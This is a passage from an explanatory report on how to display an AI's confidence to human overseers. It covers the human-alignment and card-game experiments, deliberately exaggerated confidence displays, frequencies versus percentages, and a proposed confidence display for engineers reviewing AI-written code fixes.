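| Which city a photo shows | 0.013 | 79.0 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
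| Which period a painting is from | 0.058 | 72.7 | 86.7 | 82.0 |
| Whether a comment is sarcastic | 0.224 | 82.5 | 89.9 | 86.5 |
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 0.298 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 79.9 |

People with AI advice did better than the AI alone only on the city photos, where alignment was best. This is weak support for the theory because the lead was just 0.3 points, and people came within 0.1 points of the AI on the income task, where alignment was worst, but fell 4.7 points short on paintings, where it was second best. The records do support the assumption about how people behave, since people moved further towards an answer when the AI was more confident in it, whatever they had thought at first.

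### The card-game experiment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then tested the idea with a card game in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile and stated their confidence. After seeing the AI's percentage for red, they could change their guess. Each point they won was worth 12 pence.

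The AI in the main comparison was perfectly calibrated by design. It gave each percentage for two piles, one with more red cards than the percentage implied and one with fewer by the same amount. The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards people saw. In the low-alignment group, the sample contained too few red cards when the AI's percentage was too low, and too many when the percentage was too high. A second group saw samples with the opposite bias, and a third saw unbiased samples. Each of these three groups had about 100 people. A fourth group of 100 saw the same kind of cards as the low-alignment group, but their AI had the multicalibration remedy. The other 302 of the 703 participants only supplied data for fitting that remedy.

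| Group | Maximum alignment error | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Low alignment | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Opposite bias | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Unbiased cards | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Low-alignment cards, with the remedy | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The researchers counted how often people's final guess was the colour that made up most of the pile. When the first guess was wrong, both higher-alignment groups finally chose that colour more often than the low-alignment group, by at least 15 percentage points. The evidence ratio, the odds that a difference goes in the predicted direction, was over 100. Yet the low-alignment group had the lowest measured calibration error of the three.

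The remedy achieved much less, improving final guesses by about 2 points whether the first guess had been wrong or right. When the first guess was wrong, the evidence ratio was only 2.59, which corresponds to a 72% chance that the remedy helped. When it was right, the ratio was over 100. So there is good evidence that the remedy stopped some people from abandoning a right guess, but little that it helped people correct a wrong one.

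These results fit the theory imperfectly. With the remedy, the maximum alignment error was 0.12, close to the 0.10 of the group with the opposite bias, but the improvement was 2 points instead of at least 15. The average alignment error was still more than three times as high, which may explain some of the gap. The theorem is also about the best a sensible person could do, and the groups hardly differed by that standard. Most of the 15 points must therefore come from how people actually used the number.

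The study's design may be one reason for this. When the opposite bias misled people about a pile, the AI always pointed to the right colour, with more confidence than the pile justified. When the bias in the low-alignment group misled people, the AI was too cautious or pointed to the wrong colour. People who just moved their answers part of the way towards the AI's would therefore have corrected more mistakes in the first case. This can't be the whole explanation, because people with unbiased cards also did better.

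The remedy would be harder to apply to code fixes. The researchers had to estimate 20 rates, one for each of five bins at four levels of confidence, and they had about 6,200 rounds of the game to work with after excluding inattentive participants. They also knew the exact share of red cards in every pile, whereas an engineer knows only whether each fix passed.

Alignment might help more over time, because it leaves people less to learn. With four levels of their own confidence and 12 possible AI percentages, people have 48 combinations to learn. If a higher percentage is always a better sign, they need to learn only four thresholds, one for each level of their own confidence. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, proved that this speeds up learning. They then ran learning algorithms on the records from the card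 game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that searched for thresholds made fewer serious mistakes than one that treated every combination separately, except on the income task. Nobody has yet tested whether people learn faster too.

### Showing more confidence than the evaluator has

The alignment remedy changes the number but keeps it an observed frequency, for a narrower group of cases. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, went further and deliberately exaggerated the AI's confidence. They trained a neural network to predict how people respond to advice, then searched for the display that would lead to the most accurate final answers. The displayed confidence was

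σ(αz + β),

where z is the logit of the AI's confidence in the answer it recommends. This is the formula for logistic scaling, but they fitted it to people's predicted decisions instead of to the outcomes alone. With β = 1, the lowest confidence anyone sees is 73%. The fitted β was large, because people in the data tended to ignore hesitant advice.

Fifty people per task tried the display on the same four tasks, randomly assigned to see the original or the exaggerated numbers. Stanford HAI reports that the exaggerated display might show the AI's 70% as 80%, and that accuracy rose by about 2 to 6 points. In a second sample, from the UK, accuracy rose by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for city photos. The "AI" answer was the average of earlier participants' answers, which was right on 90% of the paintings, 87% of the photos and 78% of the questions in the other two tasks.

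Simple arithmetic explains much of this. When a person and an AI disagree on a question with two options, exactly one of them is right. If exaggeration makes people switch to the AI's answer in an extra share s of these disagreements, regardless of who is right, their accuracy changes by

s × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy).

Earlier participants were right on about 64% of the paintings without advice, so switching to the AI's answer in an extra tenth of disagreements would add 0.1 × (90 − 64) = 2.6 points. For sarcasm, where people were right 73% of the time, it would add only 0.5 points. If the person is more accurate than the AI, switching more often lowers accuracy. The small accuracy gap may also be why overconfidence didn't help in the experiment with photos of three cities, where the AI was only about 5 points more accurate than the participants.

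The case for exaggeration is that people often underuse good advice. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37% of difficult questions correctly on their own and 50% after seeing an AI's answers, although they had read that the AI was historically right about 76% of the time. If the AI was about that accurate on these questions, they would have done much better by always copying it. A company that cares only about how many decisions are right could argue that a display should push people towards the better answer.

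For most overseers, the case against exaggerating the number is stronger. As with the prospect-theory correction, an exaggerated number is no longer the observed frequency, so the engineer can't compare it with a threshold or check it against her records. Exaggeration suits people who are less accurate than the evaluator, and a specialist who knows the payment code may not be one of them. It also makes the evaluator's wrong answers look more certain, and those are the answers an overseer most needs to catch. If an update made the evaluator less accurate than the people using it, the exaggeration would start to do harm.

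Any benefit may also fade. Participants in the coloured-dots experiment learned to correct for overconfident numbers when they had feedback, so developers might have to exaggerate the numbers more and more. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead users, and write that the method isn't currently suitable for practical use.

A company can encourage people to follow good advice without changing the probability it shows them. For example, it could add, "When reviewers overruled the evaluator at this level, they were right in 30 of 100 cases." This is also an observed frequency, and an engineer who knows that she does better than the other reviewers can give it less weight. It is not known whether this would work as well as exaggerating the probability.

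### Percentages, counts, words and ranges

A percentage doesn't show what it is a percentage of. "A 30% chance of rain tomorrow" normally means that it rains on 30% of the days with this forecast, but someone could think it will rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the region. An engineer could likewise mistake "62%" beside a fix for the share of tests that the fix passes.

Researchers can get denominators wrong as well. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) describes a set of images showing 3 skin cancers and 12 harmless moles as having a cancer rate of 25%. That is the ratio of cancers to harmless moles. The cancer rate is 20%, because 3 of the 15 images show cancers.

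A count prevents some of these mistakes because it states what is being counted. "62 of 100 fixes like this one pass" contains the same information as 62%, but makes clear that the number refers to fixes, not tests. A natural frequency is a count that also reflects the base rate. For the earlier monitor of dangerous code changes, "Of 540 flagged changes, 45 are dangerous" gives the overseer the figure she needs without any calculation. Cao and colleagues cite psychological research in which people neglected base rates less when information was presented as frequencies.

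One experiment asked members of the public to judge 15 photos of skin for signs of cancer, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. Participants saw no confidence figure, a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage, or the calibrated percentage expressed as a frequency. The calibrated percentage was no better than the raw one at helping people decide when to rely on the AI. The frequency did help, and it also made people less likely to stick to their first answer regardless of the evidence.

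This is some evidence for counts, but it doesn't tell us much about whether calibration helps. Calibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.11 to 0.06, but with only 50 test images in ten bins, chance alone can produce errors of that size, so the calibrated and uncalibrated percentages may have been about equally accurate. Cao and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which frequencies made people's trust more appropriate but didn't improve their decisions.

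Plain percentages influence people. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that high confidence scores made participants more willing to let the AI decide, even before they had seen its prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain, with averages of about 5.9 and 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Whether the AI's advice was correct made a smaller difference, with averages of 5.8 and 5.7. A number can therefore make an overseer more confident without making her more accurate. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which people relied more on an AI after reading that it was right 50% of the time on two-option questions, which is no better than guessing.

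Words such as "high" are less precise than numbers because readers interpret them differently. Words work better as instructions, since "test by hand" leaves little room for interpretation. But someone has to choose the probability that triggers each instruction, and an overseer who faces different losses needs to see the probability as well.

A range can also be misread, because it describes uncertainty about the average rather than the chance that a particular fix will pass. If 248 of 400 fixes passed, the true rate is probably between 57% and 67%. An engineer might conclude that the fix in front of her has a chance in that range. If the 400 are the earlier mix of database and interface fixes, with pass rates of 90% and 34%, no single fix does. The display should therefore say that the range applies to the average. None of these experiments tested ranges.

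### A display for the engineer

With invented numbers, the screen beside a fix might look like this:

| Part | Text on the screen | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | About 62 of 100 fixes like this one pass. | Cao and colleagues found that a frequency helped people decide when to rely on an AI |
| Event | "Pass" means that the fix passes the project's full test suite. | None |
| Population | Fixes to the payment code by the current assistant, with scores from 3.0 to 3.4. | None |
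| Horizon | Within one hour, including any revisions by the assistant. | None |
| Number of cases | 248 of 400 fixes passed, each for a different bug. The average rate is probably between 57% and 67%. | None |
| Date | August 2026. | None |
| Reviewer's opinion | Reviewers doubted 90 of these fixes in advance, and 31 of the 90 passed. | Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found a 2-point improvement from a similar adjustment in a card game |
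| Action | Merge without a manual test only if at least 80 of 100 pass. | None |

The line on reviewers' opinions applies the idea behind the alignment remedy but leaves the main figure unchanged. It should appear only after the engineer has recorded whether she doubts the fix, because otherwise the 62 could influence her answer. If she does doubt it, the relevant rate is 31 of 90, or 34%, with a standard error of 5 points. With a threshold of 80%, she would test the fix by hand whichever figure she used. With a threshold of 50%, she would merge it if she used the overall figure, but not if she used the figure for doubted fixes.

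Eight lines are a lot to read beside every fix, so a busy engineer may read only the first. The developers could show the frequency and the action and hide the rest behind a click, but then she might never check whether the population matches her case. An experiment could test this by mixing in fixes from the mobile app, to which the figure of 62 doesn't apply, and counting how many engineers notice.
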